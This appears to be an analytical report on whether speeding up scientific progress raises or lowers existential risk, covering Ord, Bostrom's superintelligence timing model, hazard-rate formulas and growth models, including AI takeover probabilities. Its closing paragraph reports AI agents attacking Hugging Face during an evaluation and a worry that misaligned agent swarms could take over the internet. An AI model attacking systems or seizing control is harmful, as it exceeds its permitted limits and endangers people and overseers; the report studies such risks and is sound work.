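Reaching the same future earlier has positive expected value when q, the chance that the end date is fixed, is greater than v(0)/v(T), the value of a year today divided by the value of a year at the end. If the final years would be ten times as good as today's, a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough to break even. Ord calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress, and it looks fairly strong. A civilisation that lasted until its stars burned out could be thousands of times larger and better than ours, so a very small chance would be enough. The argument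 fails if things have declined badly by the end, because the extra year might then be worse than the one we skipped.

Even if the rescue works, the benefit is small compared with a change in the chance of survival. A longer future makes survival more valuable, but it doesn't make an advance more valuable unless life keeps improving throughout. Ord estimates that if humanity could last a million years, mostly at a high and steady level, a one-year advance would be worth about as much as raising our chance of surviving the near future by one in a million. He thinks advancing all of civilisation by a year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive, and that real projects are more likely to achieve days. A one-day advance would be worth about as much as raising that chance by one in 365 million.

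A permanent speed-up has higher stakes than a one-off advance. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years left and progress becomes permanently 1% faster. If the end date doesn't move, people get about 99 more years at the final level and 99 fewer at the average level. If the end depends on progress, it comes about 99 years sooner. But Ord suspects that most things that could permanently speed up progress would have happened eventually anyway, which makes them one-off advances. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet seems to have been invented only once, so its inventors may have had a more lasting effect. Better grant review would probably come eventually anyway, as farming did, so introducing it sooner would be a one-off advance.

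All this compares the same path at different speeds, so it doesn't imply that stagnation would be harmless. If progress is fragile, as Crawford fears, a fund that kept it from stopping would change where civilisation ends up. Some people also argue that society is stable only when the economy grows by 3–5% a year. Ord finds that plausible, but points out that it would be a reason to raise growth from 2% and perhaps not from 5%.

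Faster progress could also delay human extinction by protecting us from natural disasters sooner. The fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below one in 1,000 per century, or about one in 100,000 per year. Gaining complete protection a year early would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by at most about one in 100,000. If humanity could otherwise expect to last a million years, this would still be worth up to ten times as much as the one-year advance itself. But a slightly larger increase in human-made risk would outweigh it.

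### Whether distant losses should count for less

Discounting can make a harmful advance look worthwhile. Suppose that value grows by 1.8% a year, as US income per person has, and that a one-year advance also brings extinction a year closer. People gain a year's growth in every year until extinction but lose the final year. Without discounting, the loss is always greater than the gain. At a discount rate of 5%, the advance looks beneficial if extinction was originally more than about 32 years away. At 1%, the threshold is about 73 years.

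Ord describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". The advance leaves less total value, and seems worthwhile only because the people who lose out live later. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for discounting. Ord accepts two good reasons to discount money: people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them, and a dollar saved now can earn interest. Neither applies to v(t), because it measures how well people's lives go. Another possible reason is impatience, but experiments suggest that people feel little of it when a benefit goes to somebody else, such as a child or a future generation.

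We might also discount because humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefits. That is reasonable, but the fund itself could change this danger, so it is better to put the hazard rate directly into the calculation than to use a fixed discount rate. Clancy discounts because we can't predict the effects of today's research very far ahead.

Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold even with some discounting of future benefits, but the rate would have to be tiny. At 1% a year, the value of a benefit 10,000 years away shrinks by a factor of more than 10⁴³, so even 10³⁸ lives at that distance would count for much less than one life today.

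### Things we can only have by being early

Some resources will disappear if nobody uses them in time. For the stars in the 2003 paper, Ord models faster progress as a temporary advance, in which humanity reaches its peak sooner but the stars wind down on their original schedule. A one-year advance therefore replaces a year at today's level with one near the peak. The gain is permanent, but it is only one year in a future that might last billions. An answer in the discussion of Christiano's post likewise argued that starting to expand into space earlier would add only a very small fraction to what we could reach.

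If earlier research saves a species that would otherwise have died out, the benefit lasts as long as the species does. The same is true of an ecosystem or a work of art. Ord treats such rescues as permanent gains, whose value grows with the length of the future. This is a good reason to speed up particular conservation projects, but the argument is harder to make for a general progress fund, which may also speed up the destruction of habitats.

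### People who are alive now

People alive today benefit from a better future only if it arrives in their lifetimes. On a person-affecting view, which is concerned mainly with people who already exist, extinction is bad because it kills them, and the loss of their potential descendants doesn't make it worse. Considering this view in 2003, Bostrom argued that if nobody then alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a terrible disaster, but he thought it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. If some of those people might live for an extremely long time, speed would matter to them as well as safety, because many could die of old age just before the life-extending technology arrived.

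For a rough calculation, suppose a progress fund advances ordinary medicine by one year, which adds two months to everyone's remaining life. Two months is about 0.4% of 40 years, so people alive today would break even if the advance raised the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. If we instead count every year of a billion-year future equally, the break-even increase in risk is one in a billion. The choice between these two moral views therefore changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about four million, a difference that few empirical disagreements about science funding could match.

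Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the person-affecting view to AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could provide medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now increases average life expectancy compared with never launching it when

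(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If the medicine raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The choice isn't really between now and never, so he also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

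t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if this is negative. With a 50% risk today that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Another year would then cut the risk by roughly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, most of whom a launch would probably have saved. If the risk today were only 10%, it would be best not to wait at all.

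Discounting usually favours speed, but in this model it can favour delay, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future and so count for less. If daily life after superintelligence would also be much better, discounting can favour speed again.

These results provoked strong objections. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Existing people want more than long lives for themselves, and may want their children to do well or simply not want the world to end. Bostrom acknowledges these wishes. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view,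 and he says that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Comparing average life expectancies also ignores people's caution about risk. A 3% chance of living for 1,400 years gives a slightly higher life expectancy than a guaranteed 40 years, but very few people would take that gamble. Bostrom makes a similar point about a coin flip between a doubled lifespan and immediate death. When he allows for this caution, the best launch date moves later, though usually not by much. Someone who is old or seriously ill also has more reason to hurry than someone who is young and healthy. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds it worrying that selfish actors who value their own survival can rationally accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

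The person-affecting argument is a serious reply to the view that reaching the same future earlier has no moral importance. It supports a general progress fund less than one might infer from the 97% figure, because most of the benefit comes from a single technology that would make lives 35 times longer. A fund that brings ordinary treatments forward by a few days offers far less benefit to weigh against any added risk.

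Medical progress could even make it easier to be cautious about AI. Bostrom notes that if effective anti-ageing treatments arrived before superintelligence, people could wait much longer for AI to become safe. He thinks that if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive today would still be alive at the end.

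## How the pace of progress changes total exposure to danger

A tiny change in the chance of survival can outweigh the whole benefit of reaching the same future earlier, so it matters a great deal whether faster research makes a catastrophe more likely. Faster research shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology. If some of those levels are dangerous, moving through them quickly could reduce the total danger, even if the yearly danger rises for a while. But if the danger comes from making new discoveries, making the same discoveries sooner may not help.

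### State risk and transition risk

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a state risk as a danger that accumulates with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. The longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Similarly, each year in which rival countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of nuclear war.

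A transition risk comes from going through a change, such as the arrival of a new technology, and doesn't depend on how long the change takes to arrive. Going through the change twice as fast doesn't halve the risk. Bostrom calls this "step risk", though later writers often say "transition risk".

Bostrom then imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down the world's large-scale development, including technology, while daily life continues at its usual pace. For state risks, he favours speed, as long as humanity has a realistic chance of reaching a safer condition. For transition risks, he thinks speed matters mainly because it affects how well prepared people are when the change comes. He judged state risk to be fairly low when he wrote the book. He thought an existential catastrophe would have been very unlikely if technology had stood still for ten years, so a delay would have added little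 risk and might have helped people prepare.

### Adding up the danger

We can combine the two kinds of risk in one formula. Let A be the level of technology and dA/dt the speed at which it advances. Suppose the hazard rate is

h = k(A) × (dA/dt)^z.

The factor k(A) measures how dangerous technology level A is, and z measures how strongly each year's danger depends on that year's speed of progress. If z is 0, speed has no effect on the hazard rate at a given level, so all the danger is state risk. If z is 1, doubling the number of discoveries a year doubles the yearly danger at that level.

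Total exposure, X, is the hazard rate added up over time, and the probability of survival is e^(−X). A hazard rate of 0.1% a year for a century gives an exposure of 0.1, and therefore a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

To see what speed does, we can add up the danger over levels of technology instead of over years. The time it takes to pass through a small step dA is dA divided by the speed. Multiplying the hazard rate by that time gives

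X = ∫ k(A) × (dA/dt)^(z−1) dA.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this change of variable to compare faster and slower paths through the same technologies. Both paths cover the same levels, so the effect of speed depends only on whether the exponent z − 1 is negative, zero or positive. The results below are for progress that is twice as fast, which halves the time spent at each level.

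| z | Hazard rate at a given level | Total exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | falls to 71% |
| 1 | twice as high | unchanged |
| 2 | four times as high | doubles |

At z = 0.5, faster progress makes each year at a given level more dangerous but lowers the total danger, because people spend fewer years at that level. People living through the acceleration would see the hazard rate rise and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that faster progress had made their future less safe.

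The value of z is an empirical question and probably differs between technologies. Suppose two laboratories each run a risky experiment. If the danger is the same whether they run the experiments together or one after the other, z is 1. If two accidents at once could overwhelm the same emergency services, running the experiments together is more dangerous and z is above 1. If one inspection team can watch two experiments as easily as one, z might be below 1.

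The formula also assumes that humanity will eventually reach every level of technology, and that faster research speeds up everything that affects the danger. If total exposure would be infinite at the present pace, a catastrophe is certain at that pace. A temporary acceleration can't prevent the catastrophe and may make it happen sooner. When the danger is state risk, a permanent acceleration can sometimes make total exposure finite, which gives humanity a chance of surviving.

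### A dangerous period from 2038 to 2068

Suppose that in 2038 the world enters a time of perils, a period when technology allows mass destruction but reliable protection does not yet exist. Suppose also that this period would end in 2068 at the present pace of research, and that the yearly danger is constant throughout.

A one-off advance of one year moves the start of the perils to 2037. If research is what ends the perils, their end moves to 2067, so they still last 30 years. Exposure falls only because people skip a year of the smaller danger before the perils begin.

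A lasting speed-up of 10% from the start of 2026 has a larger effect. The perils begin after 12/1.1 = 10.9 years, late in 2036. If research ends them, it does so after 42/1.1 = 38.2 years, early in 2064, and they last about 27.3 years. But if they end in 2068 regardless of the pace of research, perhaps because a treaty takes that long to negotiate, they last about 31.1 years.

| Change to research | Research ends the perils | The perils end in 2068 regardless |
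| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 years | 30 years |
| One-off advance of one year | 30 years | 31 years |
| 10% faster from 2026 | 27.3 years | 31.1 years |

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year during the perils, the total risk over that period is 2.96% without the speed-up. The speed-up lowers it to 2.69% if research ends the perils, but raises it to 3.06% if the perils end on a fixed date.

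The possible gain is larger than the possible loss because the perils would last longer than the wait before them. Let s be the number of years until the perils start, L their length, and q the probability that research ends them. A lasting speed-up reduces expected exposure during the perils if

q > s/(s + L).

Here the required chance that research would end the perils is 12/42, or about 29%. A fund could therefore make us safer even if its staff thought something other than research would probably end them. If the perils had already begun, s would be zero, and any chance that research would end them would be enough.

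This is encouraging for a fund that permanently raises the rate of progress, but much less so for one whose lead stops growing. In the earlier example, agencies would have found the better grant review for themselves ten years later. If it speeds up research from 2026 to 2036, the fund gains about a year before the perils start and no more time during them, so they still last 30 years even if research is certain to end them. The same temporary speed-up between 2040 and 2050 would shorten the perils by about a year. The fund's effect therefore depends on both the timing and the size of its improvements.

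Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calculation looks more favourable to a one-off advance because they treat the present as already dangerous. They imagine the world jumping ten years ahead, which removes ten years of danger at roughly today's hazard rate. In their illustrative simulation, that rate is 0.1% a year and rising, and the jump increases the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. The benefit would be smaller if most of the serious danger lay in the future.

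### The danger of stopping

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns that technological progress might slow to a halt at a point where people can build terrible weapons but can't yet defend against them. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff who is safer continuing to the top than clinging on until she tires. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have depended on fossil fuels without many of the technologies that can now replace them.

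If the danger is state risk, even a low hazard rate adds up. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 63% over 1,000 years if technology and the hazard rate both stay fixed. If they stay fixed for ever, catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly argue that a disaster that returned the world to 1924 might lower the danger at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other hazards of the past century again.

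In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader had the opposite intuition about a 1,000-year halt, expecting the hazard rate to fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. This would be right if the danger were nearly all transition risk. But nuclear arsenals would still exist, so stopping research seems unlikely to remove almost all the danger. The hazard rate also might not stay fixed for 1,000 years, since governments could still dismantle those arsenals or agree on better ways to manage crises.

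A later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper considers state risk and transition risk together. *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes its conclusion that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk, but that total risk is lowest at a growth rate above zero whenever there is any state risk.

We can see why by adding a state hazard s to a transition hazard c × v^z, where v is the speed of progress and today's speed is 1. Dividing by v gives the exposure for each unit of progress:

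s/v + c × v^(z−1).

If z is above 1, going faster reduces the first term and increases the second. Exposure is lowest when the state hazard equals z − 1 times the transition hazard. For z = 2, the two hazards are then equal. If the state hazard is 0.1% a year and the transition hazard is 0.02% at today's speed, the safest speed is about 2.2 times today's. If those figures are swapped, it is less than half today's speed. In this calculation, research should never stop completely, but it might need to go much slower.

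*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) says in its abstract that the safest growth rate "may easily be high". The calculation above shows how much this depends on the balance between existing dangers and new ones. The case against stagnation also gives only limited support to a progress fund, because research would continue without it. If a donor turns down a grant that would make science 1% faster, science continues without the speedup rather than halting for a thousand years.

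### Why richer societies might buy more safety

So far, we have treated the danger at each level of technology as fixed. Economists have asked whether people would spend more on reducing it as they got richer. If they did, growth could lead to safety even if new technology kept getting more dangerous.

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, provides the starting point for this work. This is the economist Charles Jones, also known as Chad, and not the Benjamin Jones who worked with Summers on the returns to research. He writes the benefit that a person gets from consumption c as

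u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

with death worth zero. The constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption stops making life better. If γ is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of c instead, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling of ū, which even infinite consumption couldn't lift it past.

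Jones begins with a game of Russian roulette. In each period, society can do research, which raises consumption by a fraction g but has a probability π of killing everyone. The hazard rate is therefore π with research and zero without it. Research is worthwhile, approximately, when

g > v(c) × π/(1 − π),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6.

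Suppose research raises consumption by 2% a year and carries a 0.1% chance of disaster. The research is worthwhile until v(c) reaches about 20, which happens when people are three times as rich as they are now if γ = 2, but more than a million times as rich if γ = 1. The shape of the welfare function therefore affects the answer far more than any plausible disagreement about the benefits of research.

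The game leaves out research that saves lives. Jones therefore builds a second model, in which scientists and workers can either raise consumption or produce life-saving goods. If h is the amount of life-saving goods per person, the death rate is

δ = h^(−β),

so a larger β means that these goods are more effective. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of life rises faster than the death rate falls, and society moves more and more of its scientists and workers into saving lives. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could. If γ is less than 1 + β, they move the other way.

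The 2013 draft of *Life and Growth* puts β between 0.10 and 0.29, so γ must exceed a threshold of at most about 1.3. Many estimates of γ are higher, though a few studies suggest it is below 1. Spending has also moved in the direction the model predicts. Health's share of US research and development rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. Across eight rich countries including the United States, it rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Clancy adds that the cost of complying with major US health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

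This is decent evidence that people buy more safety for themselves as they get richer, but much weaker evidence that they will prevent human extinction. Somebody who pays for heart surgery gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe protects everyone else for free. In Jones's second model, the death rate also depends only on spending on life-saving goods, so growth in the rest of the economy never creates new dangers.

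### When growth creates the danger

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, changes this. His model makes the hazard rate

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total production of safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant. Totals matter because the danger from nuclear weapons, for example, depends on how many there are in the world and not on the number per person.

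If ε is less than β, safety goods reduce danger more powerfully than consumption creates it, so the hazard rate falls even if society never increases the share of its resources that goes to safety. If ε is greater than β, a fixed share isn't enough to stop the hazard rate from rising. For example, if ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, when consumption doubles, safety production has to rise to about 2.5 times its old level to keep the hazard rate constant.

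In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because the value of life rises relative to consumption when γ is above 1. If ε is only moderately larger than β, the hazard rate can rise at first and then fall. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution. Faster growth makes the dangerous period start earlier and end sooner, so it can increase the yearly risk and still reduce the total. If ε is much larger than β and research runs into rapidly diminishing returns, no amount of safety spending prevents an eventual catastrophe.

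A *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad calls this model the best argument he has found for a temporary time of perils. Thorstad objects that the model ties the danger to consumption, although the most worrying dangers probably come from new technology. Even if people stopped buying more goods, they could still learn to make worse weapons.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model deals with this objection by making danger depend directly on technology. Society could consume an amount A but actually consumes only a fraction x of it. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for disease monitoring or banning a risky product. The hazard rate is

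δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the danger doubles. If they instead put all the gains into safety and keep consumption constant, x halves and the danger falls by half. People can therefore reduce the danger without consuming less, as long as β is greater than α.

Even with the best possible policy, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is greater than 1. Extra consumption then becomes less and less important compared with staying alive. The planner in the simulation discounts the future at 2% a year, so this result doesn't require unusual concern for distant generations.

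With technology growing at 2% a year and γ at 1.5, the simulated hazard rate is about 0.1% today and starts to fall roughly 25 years from now. In the long run, x shrinks by 1.2% a year, consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year, which means it takes about 170 years to halve. This slow decline explains why the chance of long-term survival is only 65% even with ideal policy. If progress were permanently 10% faster, total exposure would fall by at least a factor of 1.1, and the chance of survival would rise to at least 67.6%.

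Slow growth can be fatal in this model even if it never stops. With the same parameter values, if technology grows in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, humanity has a chance of surviving only when that power is above five. If technology improved by the same amount each year (a power of one), people would get richer and spend more on safety forever, but too slowly to avoid catastrophe.

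In the simulation, people make no sacrifices for safety until the hazard rate peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this is unappealing, but show that a small change to the hazard function allows safety efforts to begin earlier without affecting the long-run results.

### How much the result depends on good policy

The harder problem is the assumption that a planner chooses the right level of safety for the whole world and adjusts it immediately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk. They also cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020. They consider this a large underestimate of safety efforts, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and projects that also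 prevent smaller disasters. Even so, it is hard to conclude from this evidence that the world manages risk as an optimal planner would.

A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggested that greater wealth might not reduce the danger, because countries may keep spending on dangerous weapons however rich they are if each fears that a rival will conquer it. Their citizens could support that spending even if they valued their lives very highly. Peace agreements might then do more for safety than another doubling of income.

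Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example in which safety doesn't respond to technology. Danger rises in proportion to technology, while a safety factor reduces it on a fixed schedule, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total exposure is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5%. If acceleration makes it grow as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, total exposure is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The models are a serious argument for speed only if richer societies spend more on preventing catastrophe, and do so soon enough.

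### When the danger comes from new technology

Good policy can also make speed safer when the danger comes from discovery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply their hazard function by (dA/dt)^z, which makes it a version of the general formula with safety spending included. Without a policy response, acceleration lowers exposure only if z is below 1. Once people have begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers it if

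z < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

When β is 2 and γ is 1.5, the limit rises from 1 to 5. People see that faster progress is more dangerous and take greater precautions.

The size of this effect depends on whether one precaution can cover several experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs about the same however many risky experiments are under way, so running them all at once is cheaper than spreading them out and monitoring for twice as long. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates the advantage of shared precautions, and they don't claim that speed generally lowers transition risk.

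In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much transition risk people should accept in return for growth. In his model, society uses advanced AI for T years, which multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a survival probability of e^(−δT). Society should continue until the value of a year of life, v(c), equals g/δ.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a figure that Jones says he made up. In his model, society should keep using AI as long as the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ), here 10, exceeds the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption (v(c)), which starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years,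 when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, so society shouldn't start at all.

Running the same AI twice as fast would double both g and δ, which is the case where z is 1. Their ratio would stay the same, so people would stop at the same level of consumption after taking the same total risk. We can use Jones's model to judge which technologies are worth the danger, but not to argue on safety grounds for reaching them sooner or later.

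In his second model, AI poses a single risk at the moment society adopts it. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, first if AI only makes people richer and then if it also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
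| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because the welfare it can bring has a ceiling. The model puts no such ceiling on the welfare from longer life, so longer life justifies a much larger risk. This argument resembles the case for speed in Bostrom's work on the timing of superintelligence.

These percentages show when a gamble is net beneficial, but they don't show that AI makes extinction less likely. Jones assumes that people who refuse the gamble face no existential risk. If they already faced risks from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, refusing would be less attractive, particularly if AI could help reduce those risks. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider extinction worse, and so would accept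 less risk than the table indicates.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for the possibility that the danger from AI comes later. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Let p₁ be the probability that it arrives, p₂ the probability that it then takes over important decisions, and p₃ the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing. Even if its goals are good at first, there is a probability p₄ that it can't correct them when circumstances change. The chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control is

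p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is one half, p(doom) is about 19%, and a third of that comes from AI whose goals were good to begin with. Growiec and Prettner use such figures only as illustrations. To allow for dangers that appear after a takeover, they give humanity a hazard rate m(t) that can change over time, so that the chance of surviving to time t is

M(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

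With AI whose goals are good and stay correctable, m(t) is zero. Otherwise, the danger may be immediate or may build up unnoticed.

They find that a realistically cautious planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer to do without transformative AI if the danger can't be eliminated. As in Jones's work, this result depends on welfare having a ceiling. Without one, the benefits of enormous wealth can outweigh the danger, although the planner would still pay heavily for safety.

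The formula for p(doom) doesn't include the date when transformative AI arrives. If the AI was going to arrive anyway, bringing it forward by a year changes the risk only if doing so changes one of the other three probabilities. The most obvious way is by giving researchers less time to get the AI's goals right.

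## The objection that faster research leaves safety less time

Researchers trying to give an AI good goals may need more time than faster progress would leave them. So may legislators writing rules for laboratories, and diplomats negotiating arms treaties. As an objection to progress funds, this worry has three premises:

- General research funding speeds up the fields that could cause a catastrophe.
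- Some of the safety mechanisms that would protect us don't speed up along with research.
- People would have used the lost time to make themselves safer.

All three have to hold for the same technology. If a grant barely affects frontier AI, for example, AI safety researchers lose very little time, even if they badly need it.

### Which dangerous fields a general grant reaches

The premise that faster research speeds up dangerous fields is easiest to defend for biology. The life sciences are a large part of science, and Clancy notes that their fundamental advances still come mostly from academic research. Better grant review or less paperwork would therefore speed up biology, including work that could help someone make a pathogen.

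A grant can do this without paying for anything that looks like weapons research. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which argues that people trying to make biological weapons have struggled mainly with the research, whereas would-be nuclear terrorists struggled to get materials. Many laboratory techniques are hard to learn from papers. As Clancy told 80,000 Hours, people usually have to train in a laboratory and work with others, which makes it harder to do harm in secret. A cheaper tool or a clearer protocol could weaken that barrier, even if its inventor only wanted to help cancer researchers.

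Frontier AI depends much less on academic budgets. The Abundance and Growth Fund plans to spend about $40 million a year. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at about $725 billion, or about $40 million every half hour. Much of that money buys data centres that serve customers, so it isn't all research spending. Open Philanthropy's bar for a reform grant is roughly that each dollar does as much as thirty dollars of ordinary research money. Even if all the fund's spending met that bar, it would be equivalent to $1.2 billion a year, less than 0.2% of what the four firms planned. Clancy left AI out of his estimate partly because he considers it "a different bucket".

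A general fund can still affect AI indirectly. AI companies hire people who trained at universities, and a visa reform would let in machine-learning researchers along with chemists. Tools and ideas also spread in ways that are hard to foresee. Demand for video games encouraged companies to develop chips that do many calculations at once, and people put huge amounts of text on the web for reasons unrelated to AI. AI developers later used both to make large language models. Clancy's other example is Teflon. Chemists discovered it while looking for better refrigerants, and engineers then used it in seals for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

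Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a reform makes academic research 1% more productive. If academic research accounts for 80% of progress in the dangerous parts of biology but only 5% of progress in frontier AI, including indirect routes, then biology moves 0.8% faster and AI 0.05% faster. A discovery due in ten years arrives about 29 days early in biology and about two days early in AI. The 5% could be too low, but it would have to be 16 times higher for the fund to affect both fields equally.

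This difference between the fields can also count in the fund's favour. Clancy cites a 2023 working paper by Soice and colleagues on using language models as tutors for making bioweapons, though critics complained that it didn't compare them with an ordinary search engine. Suppose AI tutoring lets amateurs build a dangerous pathogen at the start of 2035, whatever the fund does, and without the fund academic biologists would produce a reliable defence at the start of 2037. If the fund makes biology 10% faster from the start of 2026, the defence arrives a year sooner, and the world faces the threat without a defence for one year instead of two.

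One person replying in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* observed that only a small portion of general economic growth goes either to the most harmful activities or to preventing disaster. This person thought that even people who believe progress studies does more harm than good would mostly consider it too unimportant to argue against. That may be right, but a funder can't learn from it whether the small effect is good or bad.

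### What sets the pace of a safety mechanism

Safety mechanisms differ in how much their pace depends on research.

| Safety mechanism | What mostly sets its pace | Effect of faster research in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines and detection tools | Laboratory work, then testing and manufacturing | Arrive somewhat sooner |
| Laws | Political negotiation and time to comply | Little change, or delay if the technology keeps changing |
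| Treaties | Relations between rival states | Little change |
| Norms among researchers | How soon a field notices a danger and agrees on a response | Little change |
| Lessons from accidents | When accidents happen, and how long people take to investigate and respond | Accidents may come sooner, with less time between them |
| Protection from another field | Progress in that field | No change unless the fund speeds up that field too |

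The Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly laboratory work can produce protection. Scientists in China released the virus's genome in January 2020. Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March, and received emergency authorisation in the United States on 18 December. Only about 65 of the roughly 340 days between the genome's release and authorisation came before the human trials. Even if all 65 had been laboratory work, doing it 10% faster would have saved about six days.

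Faster research in earlier decades could have helped much more. Scientists were able to design the vaccine so quickly because they had already spent many years studying messenger RNA and related coronaviruses. A progress fund would probably help with a future emergency in the same way, by supporting earlier research, and it would have to fund most of that research before anyone knew what the emergency was.

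Laws can take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. A later amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (2026). Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. In this case, faster technical progress also gave legislators more to do. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and they had to work out rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating everything else.

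In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same complaint about politics in general. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Treaties can be quick, but their speed has little to do with research. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force. Research does help, because better seismology makes hidden underground tests easier to detect, but it can't make a government ratify.

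A small field can agree on a norm quickly once its members are worried. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain gene-splicing experiments until they had worked out precautions. Crawford, the advocate of progress studies, approves of short pauses like this in particular fields and cites gene safety as a precedent.

People also need time to learn from accidents. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR published an investigation in late August, about six weeks later. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as this one, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Six weeks is quick for an investigation, but the companies also have to change how they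 train and contain their models and find out whether the changes worked.

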